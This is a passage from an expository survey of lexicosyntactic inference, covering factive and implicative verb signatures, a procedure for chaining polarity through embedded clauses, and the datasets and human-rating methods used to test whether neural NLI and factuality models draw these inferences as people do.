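# Lexicosyntactic inference in neural models: testing whether networks reproduce human judgements about what a sentence entails

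## Inferences that depend on the verb and its grammatical frame

A lexicosyntactic inference is a conclusion that a reader draws from a particular word in combination with the grammatical structure around it. For example, "Jo remembered that Bo left" and "Bo remembered to leave" both lead a reader to conclude that Bo left. When the sentences are negated, the conclusions differ. "Jo didn't remember that Bo left" still suggests that Bo left, but "Bo didn't remember to leave" suggests that he did not. The inference therefore depends on the verb together with the kind of clause that follows it. The name and these sentences come from *Lexicosyntactic Inference in Neural Models* (White, Rudinger and colleagues, 2018), which tests whether neural networks, programs that learn a task from examples, draw these conclusions as people do.

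The question matters in practice. A program that builds a record of events from news reports has to determine which of the events mentioned took place, and many of them are described in clauses of this kind.

Clause-embedding verbs, such as "remember", "know", "manage" and "refuse", take a clause as their complement, and the inference concerns whether that clause is true. The frame is the grammatical pattern in which the verb appears, such as "someone remembered that S", where S is a full sentence, or "someone remembered to VP", where VP is a verb phrase such as "leave". Matrix polarity is whether the main clause, which contains the embedding verb, is affirmative or negated.

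### Entailment, presupposition and implicature

A sentence entails a conclusion if a speaker cannot assert the sentence and deny the conclusion without contradiction. "Ed forgot to close the door" entails that Ed did not close it. A presupposition is something the speaker takes for granted in making the statement. "Ed forgot that the door was closed" presupposes that the door was closed. An implicature is a weaker inference that the hearer may reasonably draw but the speaker can cancel. A hearer of "Ed did not refuse to participate" will probably suppose that Ed participated, yet the speaker can add without contradiction that Ed was not even eligible. All three examples come from *Computing relative polarity for textual inference* (Nairn, Condoravdi and Karttunen, 2006), to which most later work on the subject goes back.

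Negation and questions help to distinguish entailment from presupposition. *Simple and Phrasal Implicatives* (Karttunen, 2012) states that presuppositions persist when a sentence is negated, turned into a question or put in an if-clause, and entailments do not. Linguists call this persistence "projection". "Did Ed forget that the door was closed?" still presupposes that the door was closed, while "Did Ed forget to close the door?" does not indicate whether the door was closed.

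Factive verbs presuppose that their complement is true. Kiparsky and Kiparsky introduced the term in *Fact* (1970), where they contrasted "I regret that it is raining" with "I suppose that it is raining". Only the first speaker takes it as a fact that it is raining, and she still does so if she says "I do not regret that it is raining". The Kiparskys also found a grammatical difference. "The fact that ..." can replace the plain that-clause after a factive verb, so "regret the fact that John is ill" is grammatical but "suppose the fact that John is ill" is not.

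The class of factive verbs has never had clear boundaries. Karttunen (1971), in *The Logic of English Predicate Complement Constructions*, noticed that "realize" loses its factivity in a conditional. Someone who says "If I realize later that I have not told the truth" admits only that they may not have told the truth, whereas with "regret" in place of "realize" they concede that they have not. The Kiparskys described one restrictive variety of English, Carol Kiparsky's own, and reported that a colleague, Archibald Hill, treated factive and non-factive verbs mostly alike. More recently, Degen and Tonhauser, in *Are there factive predicates?*, have pointed to disagreement over which properties define the class.

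Implicative verbs such as "manage to" and "bother to" look like factives until one negates them. "Sam managed to solve the problem" commits the speaker to Sam's having solved it, and "Sam did not manage to solve the problem" commits her to the opposite. Karttunen's explanation in 1971 was that an implicative verb expresses a condition on the event in its complement, and that the condition is both sufficient and necessary. With v for the verb and S for the complement, this amounts to two rules:

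- v(S) → S: if the condition holds, the event happened.
- not v(S) → not S: if the condition fails, the event did not happen.

The condition varies by verb. It is enough skill or ingenuity for "manage", a certain effort for "bother", and chance for "happen". The arrow is also weaker than logical implication. Anyone who asserts the left side ought to believe the right side, but the contrapositive need not hold. For example, "John didn't kiss Mary" does not license "John didn't manage to kiss Mary", because "manage" suggests that he tried.

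Some verbs follow only one of the rules. "Force" gives a sufficient condition, so "John forced Mary to stay home" implies that she stayed, but if John did not force her, she may have stayed anyway. "Be able to" gives a necessary condition, so if Sebastian was not able to leave the country, he did not leave, but if he was able to, he may still have chosen not to. Karttunen called these if-verbs and only-if-verbs, respectively; most later writers call both one-way implicatives. Verbs such as "want to", "decide to" and "hope that" follow neither rule and are called neutral.

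### Signatures

A signature records these inferences as two signs separated by a slash. The first sign shows what follows about the complement when the main clause is affirmative, and the second shows what follows when the main clause is negated. A plus means that the complement is true, a minus that it is false, and an "o" that nothing follows. Ross and Pavlick (2019) use this slash notation in *How well do NLI models capture verb veridicality?* Karttunen's own notation pairs each polarity with its entailment, so "manage to" is written as ++|−−. The three signs can be combined in nine ways, and English has verbs for all of them.

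| Signature | Verb and frame | Affirmative sentence, and what follows | Negated sentence, and what follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| +/+ (factive) | forget that | Ed forgot that the door was closed: it was closed | Ed did not forget that the door was closed: it was closed |
| −/− (counterfactive) | pretend that | Ed pretended that the door was closed: it was not | Ed did not pretend that the door was closed: it was not |
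| +/− | manage to | Ed managed to leave: he left | Ed did not manage to leave: he did not leave |
| −/+ | forget to | Ed forgot to close the door: he did not close it | Ed did not forget to close the door: he closed it |
| +/o | force to | Kim forced Mary to leave: Mary left | Kim did not force Mary to leave: nothing follows |
| −/o | refuse to | Ed refused to participate: he did not | Ed did not refuse to participate: nothing follows |
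| o/− | attempt to | Ed attempted to leave: nothing follows | Ed did not attempt to leave: he did not leave |
| o/+ | hesitate to | Kim hesitated to speak her mind: nothing follows | Kim did not hesitate to speak her mind: she spoke it |
| o/o (neutral) | want to | Ed wanted to leave: nothing follows | Ed did not want to leave: nothing follows |

An "o" describes strict meaning only, and people still often draw a conclusion in those cells. A verb is veridical in a given frame if the sentence licenses the conclusion that the verb's complement is true. "Force to" is veridical in affirmative sentences but not under negation.

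"Forget" appears twice in the table. It is factive (+/+) with a that-clause and a negative implicative (−/+) with an infinitive. The two frames support opposite inferences in affirmative sentences and the same inference under negation. A signature is therefore a property of a verb in a frame, and any dictionary of signatures has to list the two together. The best-known list began with Nairn and colleagues, who went through the clause-taking verbs of English in order of frequency in the British National Corpus. Several annotators judged each verb by looking at real uses found by web search. On a first pass they classified 400 of 1,250 relevant verbs, and roughly a third of those carried an implication of some kind. PARC, the Californian research centre where they worked, later released a list of 114 entries for simple implicative verbs, each with its frame, its type and an example sentence.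 An asterisk marks doubtful entries. For example, "Ed established that Mary had arrived" entails that she arrived, but the compilers could not settle whether the negated sentence entails that she did not arrive or only suggests it.

What a sentence entails can depend on more than whether the verb is followed by "that" or "to". Karttunen's 2012 paper covers more than 300 combinations of a verb with a noun. Someone who wastes an opportunity to do something does not do it (−/+), but someone who wastes money to do something does it (+/−), so whoever "wasted $10 to buy" a game bought the game. Occasionally even the verb and frame together do not determine the inference. "Ed did not wait to call for help" can mean that he called at once or that he never called, depending on which of two possible complements of "wait" the writer left out.

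### Working out the inference through several verbs

When clause-embedding verbs are stacked, the inferences a verb supports can depend on negation higher in the sentence. In "Ed didn't manage to remember to open the door", the clause with "remember" contains no negation of its own, yet the sentence entails that Ed did not open the door. In 1971, Karttunen chained his rules by hand through a sentence with two negations and four stacked predicates to infer that Sheila did not try a new detergent, though he acknowledged that most people are unsure at first. Nairn and colleagues later turned this chaining into a procedure that a computer can run, working from the main clause down through the embedded clauses.

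1. Split the sentence into contexts. The sentence as a whole is the top context, T. Each complement opens a new context, and so does each "not".
2. Give every context C two sets. ⊕C contains the contexts relative to which C is positive, and ⊖C those relative to which it is negative. Every context is positive relative to itself, so the top starts with ⊕T = {T} and an empty ⊖T.
3. Take the next context down, and look up the signature of the word that links it to its parent context, p. "Not" has the signature −/+, the same as "forget to".
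4. Use the sign before the slash to place the parent's positive set. If it is a plus, ⊕p goes into ⊕C; if it is a minus, ⊕p goes into ⊖C; if it is an "o", ⊕p drops out.
5. Use the sign after the slash in the same way to place the parent's negative set, ⊖p.
6. When no contexts remain, look for T. If T is in ⊕C, the author is saying that the event in C happened. If T is in ⊖C, it did not happen. If T is in neither set, the sentence leaves the matter open.

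Nairn and colleagues present the rules of steps 4 and 5 as alternatives, but for a factive both apply at once. The procedure therefore has to include both of the parent's sets, or it would miss the inference from "Ed did not forget that the door was closed" to "The door was closed".

Here is the procedure on "Ed did not forget to manage to leave".

| Context | Content | Linking word | ⊕ | ⊖ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
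| T | the whole sentence | none | T | empty |
| N | Ed forgets to manage to leave | not (−/+) | N | T |
| F | Ed manages to leave | forget to (−/+) | F, T | N |
| M | Ed leaves | manage to (+/−) | M, F, T | N |

"Ed did not forget to manage to leave" entails that Ed left. "Not" and "forget to" each reverse the polarity, so together they bring it back to positive, and "manage to" leaves it unchanged. Without "not", the sentence becomes "Ed forgot to manage to leave", which entails that he did not leave.

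"Jo refused to admit that Bo left" mixes a one-way implicative with a factive.

| Context | Content | Linking word | ⊕ | ⊖ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | the whole sentence | none | T | empty |
| R | Jo admits that Bo left | refuse to (−/o) | R | T |
| A | Bo leaves | admit that (+/+) | A, R, T | empty |

Jo did not admit it, since T is in ⊖R, and Bo left, since T is in ⊕A. The refusal makes the admission false but does not affect the inference that Bo left. This answer depends on the entry for "admit that", which Ross and Pavlick list as +/+. The Kiparskys put "admit" and "remember" among the verbs that can take either factive or non-factive complements. If one enters "admit that" as +/o instead, T drops out at the last step and the sentence leaves open whether Bo left.

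A verb with an "o" in its signature supports no conclusion in at least one environment, positive or negative. "Ed attempted to leave" leaves open whether he left. "Ed refused to attempt to leave" entails that he did not leave, because "refuse" puts the attempt in a negative environment, where "attempt to" supports a conclusion. "Ed refused not to attempt to leave" again leaves the question open. A program that only counted negative words would get sentences like these wrong.

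Because the procedure uses sets rather than a single plus or minus, it can answer questions about other people's beliefs. At the top level, "John believes that Ed managed to leave" implies nothing about whether Ed left, since "believe" is neutral. But the leaving is positive relative to the context of John's beliefs, so a program can conclude that John believes Ed left.

Presuppositions fit the scheme less well. According to the Kiparskys, a presupposed complement stays presupposed however deeply it is embedded. "John appears to regret evicting his grandmother" presupposes the eviction, although "appear" is neutral about the regret. The procedure treats a factive like any other entry in the dictionary, so a neutral verb above it removes T from both sets before the procedure reaches "regret", which leaves open whether the eviction happened. Nairn and colleagues claimed to handle only simple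 factive constructions and the interaction of factives with implicatives. This gap does not affect sentences with a single embedding verb, which make up most tests of neural models.

### The two tasks and the kinds of model

Researchers present these inferences to a model in one of two forms. In natural language inference (NLI), the model receives a premise and a hypothesis and classifies whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. In event factuality prediction, it receives a sentence with an event word marked and predicts a number for how far the author presents that event as having happened. *Neural models of factuality* (Rudinger, White and Van Durme, 2018) uses a scale from −3 (certainly did not happen) to 3 (certainly happened). Earlier datasets used a variety of labels, and *Integrating Deep Linguistic Features in Factuality Prediction over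 Unified Datasets* (Stanovsky et al., 2017) mapped three of these datasets onto a single scale so that one model could be trained and tested on all of them.

Jiang and de Marneffe (2021), in *He Thinks He Knows Better than the Doctors*, show one item in both forms, using a sentence from Ross and Pavlick's data.

| | NLI | Event factuality prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Input, affirmative | Premise: The man managed to stay on his horse. Hypothesis: The man stayed on his horse. | The man managed to **stay** on his horse. |
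| Expected answer | entailment | 3 |
| Input, negated | Premise: The man did not manage to stay on his horse. Hypothesis: The man stayed on his horse. | The man did not manage to **stay** on his horse. |
| Expected answer | contradiction | −2.5 |

The numbers are averages of human ratings, which Jiang and de Marneffe rescaled from a range of −2 to 2. People were slightly less sure about the man who did not manage to stay on than about the man who did, a difference that the NLI labels lose. NLI has the advantage that the question is an ordinary sentence, so a model trained on general-purpose NLI data can answer it without further preparation. The neutral label is essential because a test of signatures has to distinguish a minus from an "o". The PASCAL challenge, an early public competition in textual inference, merged "false" and "unknown" into one answer, and on that scoring "Ed forgot to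 leave" and "Ed wanted to leave" get the same label for "Ed left".

Four terms recur in this literature. A recurrent network reads a sentence word by word, and at each step it updates a list of numbers called its hidden state. Rudinger and colleagues ran theirs in both directions and predicted the factuality score from the hidden state at the event word. BERT, which Google released in 2018, relates all the words of a sentence to one another at once. It was first trained to fill in words blanked out of a large body of text. Fine-tuning means continuing to train such a network on labelled examples of a particular task, usually after adding a small output layer for the answer. A prompted large language model is a much larger text-predicting network that gets no training for the task. The experimenter writes the question in plain words and takes the model's reply as its answer.

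When a model is tested by prompting, the wording of the question can affect the result. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) posed each problem in five forms, asking, for instance, whether a statement was true, was correct, or followed. One version of Google's Gemma 4 got every item right when asked about validity and half right when asked what followed.

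## Choosing the test sentences

Researchers can write test sentences from a template in which every word except the verb under test has as little content as possible, which is called bleaching. They can also take sentences from newspapers, novels and conversations. Bleached sentences isolate what the verb and its frame contribute, but they don't sound like ordinary speech. Real sentences contain names, facts and opinions that affect what a reader concludes, and most of them use one of a few common verbs. Some researchers instead convert sentences that people have already annotated for another purpose into premise-hypothesis pairs, which is known as recasting.

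### Bleached sentences: MegaVeridicality2

To bleach a test sentence, the experimenter replaces the nouns with indefinite expressions such as "someone", and every verb except the one under test with "do", "have" or "happen". Kane, Gantt and White (2021), in *Intensional Gaps*, explain the need for this with the sentence "Jo knew that Napoleon was defeated at Waterloo". A reader who agrees that Napoleon was defeated there may have inferred this from "knew" or from her knowledge of history, and the experimenter cannot tell which. "Someone knew that a particular thing happened" avoids the problem, because nobody has a prior opinion about whether a particular thing happened.

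White and colleagues built the bleached dataset, MegaVeridicality2, for their 2018 tests. They built it in five steps, the first two of which come from earlier work.

1. Rate verbs in frames. White and Rawlins (2020), in *Frequency, acceptability, and selection*, describe how they put 1,000 clause-taking verbs into 50 frames each and asked people how acceptable the 50,000 resulting sentences were, on a scale from 1 to 7. The result is a dataset called MegaAcceptability.
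2. Keep a verb in a frame only if people found it acceptable there. For that-clauses, White and Rawlins (2017), in *The role of veridicality and factivity in clause selection*, kept 517 verbs: 348 in the active frame only ("Someone thought that ..."), 142 in the passive frame only ("Someone was bothered that ...") and 27 in both. That makes 544 pairs of a verb and a frame.
3. Add frames with infinitives, such as "managed to" and "wanted someone to".
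4. For three of the infinitive patterns, write one version with an event ("do a particular thing") and one with a state ("have a particular thing").
5. Write every sentence twice, once affirmative and once with "not" on the verb under test.

The nine frames contain 1,969 verb-frame pairs, and therefore 3,938 sentences.

| Frame | Example (affirmative) | Verbs |
|---|---|---|
| active, that-clause | Someone knew that a particular thing happened | 375 |
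| passive, that-clause | Someone was told that a particular thing happened | 169 |
| "for" and infinitive | Someone needed for a particular thing to happen | 184 |
| object and infinitive, event | Someone wanted a particular person to do a particular thing | 197 |
| object and infinitive, state | Someone wanted a particular person to have a particular thing | 128 |
| passive and infinitive, event | A particular person was overjoyed to do a particular thing | 278 |
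| passive and infinitive, state | A particular person was overjoyed to have a particular thing | 256 |
| plain infinitive, event | A particular person managed to do a particular thing | 217 |
| plain infinitive, state | A particular person managed to have a particular thing | 165 |

Some infinitive frames give the complement its own subject and others do not, because this can change the inference. "Bo remembered to leave" implies that Bo left, but "Jo remembered Bo to have left" implies neither that he left nor that he did not. The frames separate events from states for a different reason. "Jo believed Mo to be intelligent" is good English, while "Jo believed Mo to run around the park" sounds odd. White and colleagues connect this contrast with differences in when readers take the embedded situation to hold, which also seem to affect whether they take it to be true.

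"Pretend" is in the dataset in at least three of the nine frames, which gives these six sentences:

| Complement | Affirmative | Negated | Question to the raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| that-clause | Someone pretended that a particular thing happened. | Someone didn't pretend that a particular thing happened. | Did that thing happen? |
| infinitive, event | A particular person pretended to do a particular thing. | A particular person didn't pretend to do a particular thing. | Did that person do that thing? |
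| infinitive, state | A particular person pretended to have a particular thing. | A particular person didn't pretend to have a particular thing. | Did that person have that thing? |

Ten people answered each question with "yes", "maybe or maybe not" or "no". For the models, White and colleagues replaced "a particular person" and "a particular thing" with "someone" and "something". This could affect the meaning of negated sentences. "Someone didn't know that a particular thing happened" is about one event of which the person was unaware, but "Someone didn't know that something happened" can also mean that the person was unaware that anything had happened.

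### What bleaching costs

Some sentences that passed the acceptability filter are poor English, such as "Someone was declined to have something", "Someone was refused to do something" and "Someone feigned to have something". People seem to correct such sentences mentally, since raters leaned clearly towards "no" when asked whether the person who "was declined to have" something had it. If a model gets this item wrong, it may have failed to draw the inference or merely failed to interpret the sentence.

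The experimenter's choice of cut-off affects how many odd sentences get through. For a later bleached dataset about beliefs and wishes, Kane and colleagues set the cut-off by reading the least acceptable sentences that would get in. They chose an average rating of roughly 4.5 out of 7 for most frames, but raised it to about 6 for frames like "A demanded that C happen", because they suspected that some raters had overlooked the missing "-ed" and read "happen" as "happened".

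Counts of how often each verb occurs in each frame in a large corpus are a poor substitute for acceptability ratings, though cheaper to collect, because a verb can be rare in a frame and still be fully acceptable there. According to White and Rawlins, frequency explains at best less than a third of the information about acceptability.

A more serious limit is that MegaVeridicality2 has only one sentence for each combination of verb, frame and polarity. Ten ratings of one sentence show how far people agree about that sentence, but not whether the same verb would lead to the same conclusion in another. The event and state versions come closest to a repetition, but White and colleagues included both because they expected them to differ.

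There is some evidence that bleached sentences stand in well for ordinary ones. White and Rawlins checked the method for acceptability on a small set of verbs, against a more standard way of collecting judgements, before applying it to all 1,000. For inferences, White (2021), in *A broad-coverage semantic classification of the English clause-embedding lexicon*, compared bleached sentences with five corpus sentences for each verb and frame in a validation set. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.8, which leaves about a third of the variation unexplained. The ratings concerned neg-raising, the tendency to hear "I don't think that it happened" as "I think that it didn't happen", so this result is only indirect evidence that bleached sentences work for judgements about whether the complement is true. White considers bleaching safe for finding patterns across the lexicon but advises caution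 about using the data to study individual verbs.

The method's main advantage is that it covers rare verbs. Linguists had proposed that the verbs that take both "that" and "whether", such as "know", are the factive or veridical ones. White and Rawlins tested this on their 517 verbs and concluded that the apparent correlation came partly from looking only at frequent verbs. A model could likewise do well on "know" and "think" but fail on most other verbs. But a wrong answer about "feign" or "disallow" may only mean that the word was rare in the model's training data, so rare verbs test vocabulary as well as inference.

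### Sentences from a corpus: Ross and Pavlick

Ross and Pavlick searched MultiNLI, a large general-purpose NLI dataset, for sentences in which a verb is followed by "to" and a verb phrase, or by "that" and a sentence. To control the polarity themselves, they removed sentences that already contained a negative word, an "if" or a passive such as "was intended to". They also left out telephone conversations, where the automatic grammatical analysis was unreliable. They drew at most 40 of the remaining sentences for each verb, favouring short ones, and built the negated versions automatically.

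They then extracted the complement from each sentence, changing the form of its verb where necessary, so "David Plotz failed to change my mind" yielded "David Plotz changed my mind". The extracted complement was the hypothesis in two NLI pairs, one with the original sentence as premise and one with its negation.

Three people rated each pair. If any of them marked a sentence as making no sense, Ross and Pavlick removed both of its pairs. They also dropped every verb with fewer than four remaining sentences, which left 1,498 sentences, 2,996 pairs and 137 verbs, counting "hope to" and "hope that" separately. Most verbs have around ten sentences, so the dataset can show how much the ratings for one verb vary from sentence to sentence.

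The verbs are distributed very unevenly over the signatures.

| Signature | Verbs | Sentences | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| +/+ | 15 | 212 | realize that |
| +/− | 9 | 100 | manage to |
| −/+ | 2 | 25 | forget to |
| o/+ | 6 | 63 | suspect that |
| o/− | 1 | 28 | attempt to |
| −/o | 3 | 55 | refuse to |
| +/o | 8 | 80 | show that |
| o/o | 93 | 935 | hope to |

"Attempt to" is the only verb with the signature o/−, and no verb has the counterfactive signature −/−, that of "pretend that". The o/o row also includes verbs that are not neutral, because Ross and Pavlick took the signatures from a hand-made dictionary and assigned o/o to every verb it did not contain. As a result, "happen to" counts as neutral, although Karttunen treated it as an implicative and Ross and Pavlick use "I happened to look up" to illustrate +/−. "See that" is factive in their list, while "saw that" appears as a separate,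 neutral verb. These errors do not affect the human ratings, but they do affect any average taken over a signature.

Automatic negation causes a different problem. From "Everyone knows that the CPI is the most accurate", the procedure produced "Everyone does not know that the CPI is the most accurate". The new sentence can mean that nobody knows it or that not everyone does, and only the second reading simply denies the original. "Many felt that its inclusion was a mistake" became "Many did not feel that its inclusion was a mistake", and both can be true if opinion was divided. With a first-person subject, "not" can change the speaker's attitude to the complement. "I do not know that I was born to succeed" suggests that the speaker doubts it, whereas "He does not know that the answer is 5" presupposes that the answer is 5.

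The pairing is still useful, because without it a tester sees only half of a verb's signature. *NOPE* (2021), a corpus of presuppositions from real English text, also compares each premise with its negated version. It covers several kinds of presupposition and deliberately includes non-factive verbs such as "think" and "say", on the grounds that no sharp line separates them from the factives. In some of its examples with implicative verbs, annotators found that the hypothesis followed from the negated premise but not from the original. A −/+ verb such as "fail to" should produce this pattern, which a test with only affirmative premises would miss.

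### Passages with their context: the CommitmentBank

Linguists test whether an inference projects in several environments besides negation. *The CommitmentBank* (de Marneffe, Simons and Tonhauser, 2019) collects real passages in which a clause-embedding verb appears under negation, under a modal such as "might", in a question or in an if-clause. Each of the 1,200 passages has one target sentence and up to two sentences or turns of preceding context. The passages come from the Wall Street Journal, the fiction in the British National Corpus, and Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations.

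A program found the candidates by parsing the three corpora, and people then checked them. They discarded 60% of the candidates from newspapers, 70% from fiction and 40% from conversations. Some were the program's errors. In others, the target sentence quoted someone other than the speaker of the context, or the complement could not stand alone. For example, in a sentence about "drug makers that could prove Mindy Hymowitz's mother didn't use their pill", "their" has no fixed referent outside the sentence. For each remaining passage, the researchers wrote the complement out by hand. "I didn't know she had a sense of humor" follows a remark about a child called Artemis, so raters had to say how certain the speaker was that Artemis had a sense of humour. Doing this by hand avoids the errors of automatic extraction but limits the size of the dataset.

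The counts reflect how people write and speak. Negation accounts for 603 of the 1,200 passages, modals for 313, questions for 167 and if-clauses for 117. "Think" is the verb in 386 passages, 265 of them under negation, so an average over all passages depends heavily on "I don't think that ...". Ten of the 48 verbs occur in only one passage each.

Some of the selected modals also turned out not to express uncertainty, which a test of projection requires. In "Stuart could see that the red car was going to turn back", "could" describes an ability, and the sentence reports that Stuart did see it. When de Marneffe and colleagues restricted their analysis to modals that express uncertainty, 982 passages remained. Their released data include the type of each modal and the tense, subject and genre of each item, so others can make the same selection.

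When test sentences appear in real context, a reader may be sure about the complement because of earlier text in the passage or common knowledge, which is the problem bleaching was meant to solve. To gauge this, de Marneffe and colleagues showed raters 558 of the newspaper and fiction passages without the target sentence and asked the same question about the complement. For 74% of the passages, the average answer was between −1 and 1 on the scale from −3 to 3, so raters could infer little from the context alone. They could infer more from the remaining quarter, which a tester can identify and treat separately.

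The CommitmentBank has two limitations for studying signatures. Its complements are all full clauses, so it has no examples of "manage to" or "refuse to". Every target verb also appears in an environment that normally blocks entailment, so there are no plain affirmative sentences for comparison.

### Recasting annotations as NLI pairs

Passages rated from −3 to 3 suit event factuality prediction, but a model trained on NLI needs labelled sentence pairs. Recasting turns the rated passages into such pairs. White and others proposed it as a general framework in *Inference is Everything* (2017), and Poliak and others used it in 2018. The aim was to find out which phenomena ordinary NLI models could handle, and White and colleagues cite this work as an inspiration for their own test.

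Jiang and de Marneffe (2019), in *Evaluating BERT for natural language inference*, recast the CommitmentBank. The context and target sentence became the premise and the embedded clause became the hypothesis. One premise ends with "Would you say that Abie was clever?", and its hypothesis is "Abie was clever". The label depended on the ratings:

- entailment if at least 80% of the ratings were between 1 and 3;
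- neutral if at least 80% were exactly 0;
- contradiction if at least 80% were between −3 and −1.

They discarded everything else. In one conversation about steroids, for example, a speaker learns that a man's muscle turned to fat and replies "I didn't know it did that". Five raters answered 0, three gave negative answers and four gave positive ones, so they left the passage out of the recast version.

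Of the 1,200 passages, 556 were kept: 251 entailments, 268 contradictions and only 37 neutral items. The rule helps make neutral items scarce, because three ratings counted towards each of the other labels and only one towards neutral. The test portion contains 16 neutral items, so a single error changes a model's score on that class by about six percentage points. The recast CommitmentBank is therefore a weak test of any "o" in a signature.

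Annotators who make NLI data usually write a hypothesis to fit a given label, and they tend to leave clues to the label in the wording. Recasting reduces this problem by using a clause already in the text as the hypothesis. However, getting clean labels meant discarding more than half of the passages, the ones on which people were divided. A high score on the recast items therefore shows only how well a model does where people agree.

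### Extracting clauses from text on a large scale

Both corpus datasets contain too few verbs, and a larger corpus might supply more. *Automatic Extraction of Clausal Embedding Based on Large-Scale English Text Data* (Carslaw, Milton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that finds embedded clauses. The tool parses each sentence into a tree and counts a subordinate clause as embedded if the nearest larger phrase above it is a verb phrase. It rejects the clause if that phrase is a noun phrase, as in "a man that John mentioned". Further rules identify the verb or adjective the clause depends on and sort the clauses into statements and types of question.

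On a hand-annotated set of sentences, the tool found 91% of the clauses present, and 90% of the clauses it reported were correct. A simpler program that matched patterns of words found just as many, but only 54% of its reports were correct. Carslaw and colleagues then ran the tool on a sample of Dolma, an open collection of text for training language models, and obtained 28,968,073 embedded clauses, about 19 million of them statements.

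This is progress for that-clauses. A tester who wants twenty natural sentences with "acknowledge that" can now look them up, which addresses the lack of variety in MegaVeridicality2. The collection also includes adjectives, such as "be certain", which MegaAcceptability's list of verbs does not cover systematically. The tool found 29,654 different one-word verbal predicates, but this count probably includes many misspellings and parsing errors, since MegaAcceptability has only about 1,000 verbs.

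To reduce false reports, the tool rejects every clause that begins with "to" or "for", which leaves out "manage to", "refuse to" and "forget to". The two-way and one-way implicatives, which any test of signatures depends on, are therefore largely absent. Five of the nine frames in MegaVeridicality2 have a complement that begins with "to" or "for".

The extracted sentences also need further work before they can serve as a test. Carslaw and colleagues collected no judgements about whether the embedded clauses are true. Their annotation of the embedding verb leaves out negation words, so a tester has to check separately whether the matrix clause is negated. Common verbs still dominate, and some of the matches are spurious. The verb "mean" is far more frequent than its acceptability ratings would suggest, partly because the tool picks up "I mean" as a filler in sentences like "I mean who doesn't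 go". Roughly one in ten of the tool's reports is wrong, so somebody still has to read the sentences, as de Marneffe and colleagues did for theirs.

### Matching the sentences to the claim

Since no available set of sentences suits every purpose, the choice should start from what the tester wants to be able to conclude.

1. Write the claim down with its verbs, frames and environments. A claim about signatures needs affirmative and negated sentences, and a claim about projection needs questions, modals or if-clauses as well.
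2. If the claim is about what the verb and frame contribute, use bleached sentences and write several for each combination. Changing the fillers is an easy way to do this: Kane and colleagues use letters, as in "A knew that C happened". Have native speakers reject the sentences that are not English.
3. If the claim is about ordinary text, use real passages with their context, limit the number per verb, and ask people about the complement once without the target sentence.
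4. Read every negated sentence. Where the subject is "everyone", "many" or "most", rewrite it ("Not everyone knows that ...") or drop it.
5. Count the verbs and sentences for each signature before running any model. If a signature has one verb, report the result as a result about that verb.
6. For rare verbs, check separately that the model knows what the word means, and report them apart from the common ones.
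7. If the test requires NLI labels, publish the number of items that the agreement rule removed, and keep those items with their original ratings for a graded comparison.

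## Collecting human judgements and scoring a model against them

Researchers usually score a model against the judgements of ordinary readers, whom they recruit online and pay a few cents per item. Readers often draw conclusions that the verb's signature does not support, so the researcher has to decide whether the model should match the readers or the signature. The score also depends on the wording of the question, the number of readers and the method of combining their answers.

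MegaVeridicality2 contains the sentence "A particular person didn't decline to do a particular thing". "Decline to" has the signature −/o, so strictly speaking the negated sentence entails nothing about whether the person did the thing, and its expected score is 0 on a scale from −3 (did not happen) to 3 (happened). Jiang and de Marneffe report an average human score of 1.5 for the sentence. As an invented example, ten people would produce this average if six answered "yes", three "maybe or maybe not" and one "no" when asked whether the person did the thing.

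### Wording the question

White and colleagues asked about the event: "Did that person do that thing?" Ross and Pavlick asked to what extent the hypothesis was true, given the premise. Other researchers ask what the speaker believes. Degen and Tonhauser told participants to imagine overhearing a question at a party, such as "Did Sandra discover that Julian dances salsa?", and asked whether the speaker was certain that Julian dances salsa. In a separate experiment, they presented statements such as "Melissa knows that Danny ate the last cupcake" as true and asked whether it followed that Danny ate it.

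Both experiments used the same 20 predicates, but their order changed considerably. Here are the ranks of eight of them, from 1 (weakest inference to the complement) to 20 (strongest).

| Predicate | Is the speaker certain? (asked about questions) | Does it follow? (asked about true statements) |
|---|---|---|
| think | 3 | 2 |
| be right | 2 | 19 |
| prove | 6 | 20 |
| hear | 15 | 4 |
| inform | 17 | 7 |
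| discover | 16 | 17 |
| see | 18 | 18 |
| know | 19 | 15 |

Someone who asks "Did Sandra hear that Julian dances salsa?" probably believes that he does, but "Sandra heard that Julian dances salsa" may report a rumour. The pattern reverses with "be right": if Sandra is right that Julian dances salsa, then he does, but someone who asks whether she is right evidently does not know. Much of the difference between the two experiments therefore comes from their sentences, since one used questions and the other affirmative statements. Even so, a dataset built on one task cannot replace one built on the other.

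A test of signatures needs the same question for the affirmative and the negated sentence, and an answer scale that distinguishes a false complement from an unknown one. Degen and Tonhauser's certainty scale ran from "no" to "yes", so a speaker who is sure that the complement is false and a speaker who has no idea both belong at the "no" end. This did not matter for their purpose, measuring projection. De Marneffe and colleagues gave the CommitmentBank a scale with a negative half to distinguish these cases.

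Instructions and practice items also influence the answers. Ross and Pavlick gave no examples of borderline cases, because they did not want to tell raters how much to rely on common sense. Degen and Tonhauser began their experiments on what follows from a sentence with two practice items: "Drew is correct that Patty lives in Canada" and "Drew believes that Patty lives in Canada". Participants who rated the second in the upper half of the scale were told why that was wrong, and nobody could continue without a plausible answer to both. This teaches participants to read "believe" strictly, without assuming that the belief is true, so we should expect them to make fewer generous inferences than Ross and Pavlick's raters.

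### Scales, annotators and exclusions

The main datasets differ in how people answered and how many people judged each item. Pavlick and Kwiatkowski (2019), who studied disagreement in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, collected far more ratings per item than anyone else in the table.

| Dataset | Answer | People per item | What the researchers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| MegaVeridicality2 | yes, maybe or maybe not, no | 10 | one value from a statistical model |
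| Ross and Pavlick | five points, −2 to 2 | 3 | mean |
| CommitmentBank | seven points, −3 to 3 | at least 8 | mean |
| Pavlick and Kwiatkowski | slider, −50 to 50, numbers hidden | 50 | all the ratings |

The choice between a slider and a yes/no answer seems to matter little for the ranking of verbs. Degen and Tonhauser ran each experiment both ways and found nearly the same order of predicates, with a rank correlation of 0.983 for the certainty question and 0.989 for the question about what follows. The number of people answering matters more. In the invented example, the ten answers have a standard error of about 0.7 on the scale from −3 to 3, so another ten people could easily produce an average of 0.8 or 2.2. With three people the standard error would be about 1.2, and with fifty about 0.3. Ross and Pavlick's ratings of single sentences are therefore rough, though their averages over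 ten sentences with the same verb are better.

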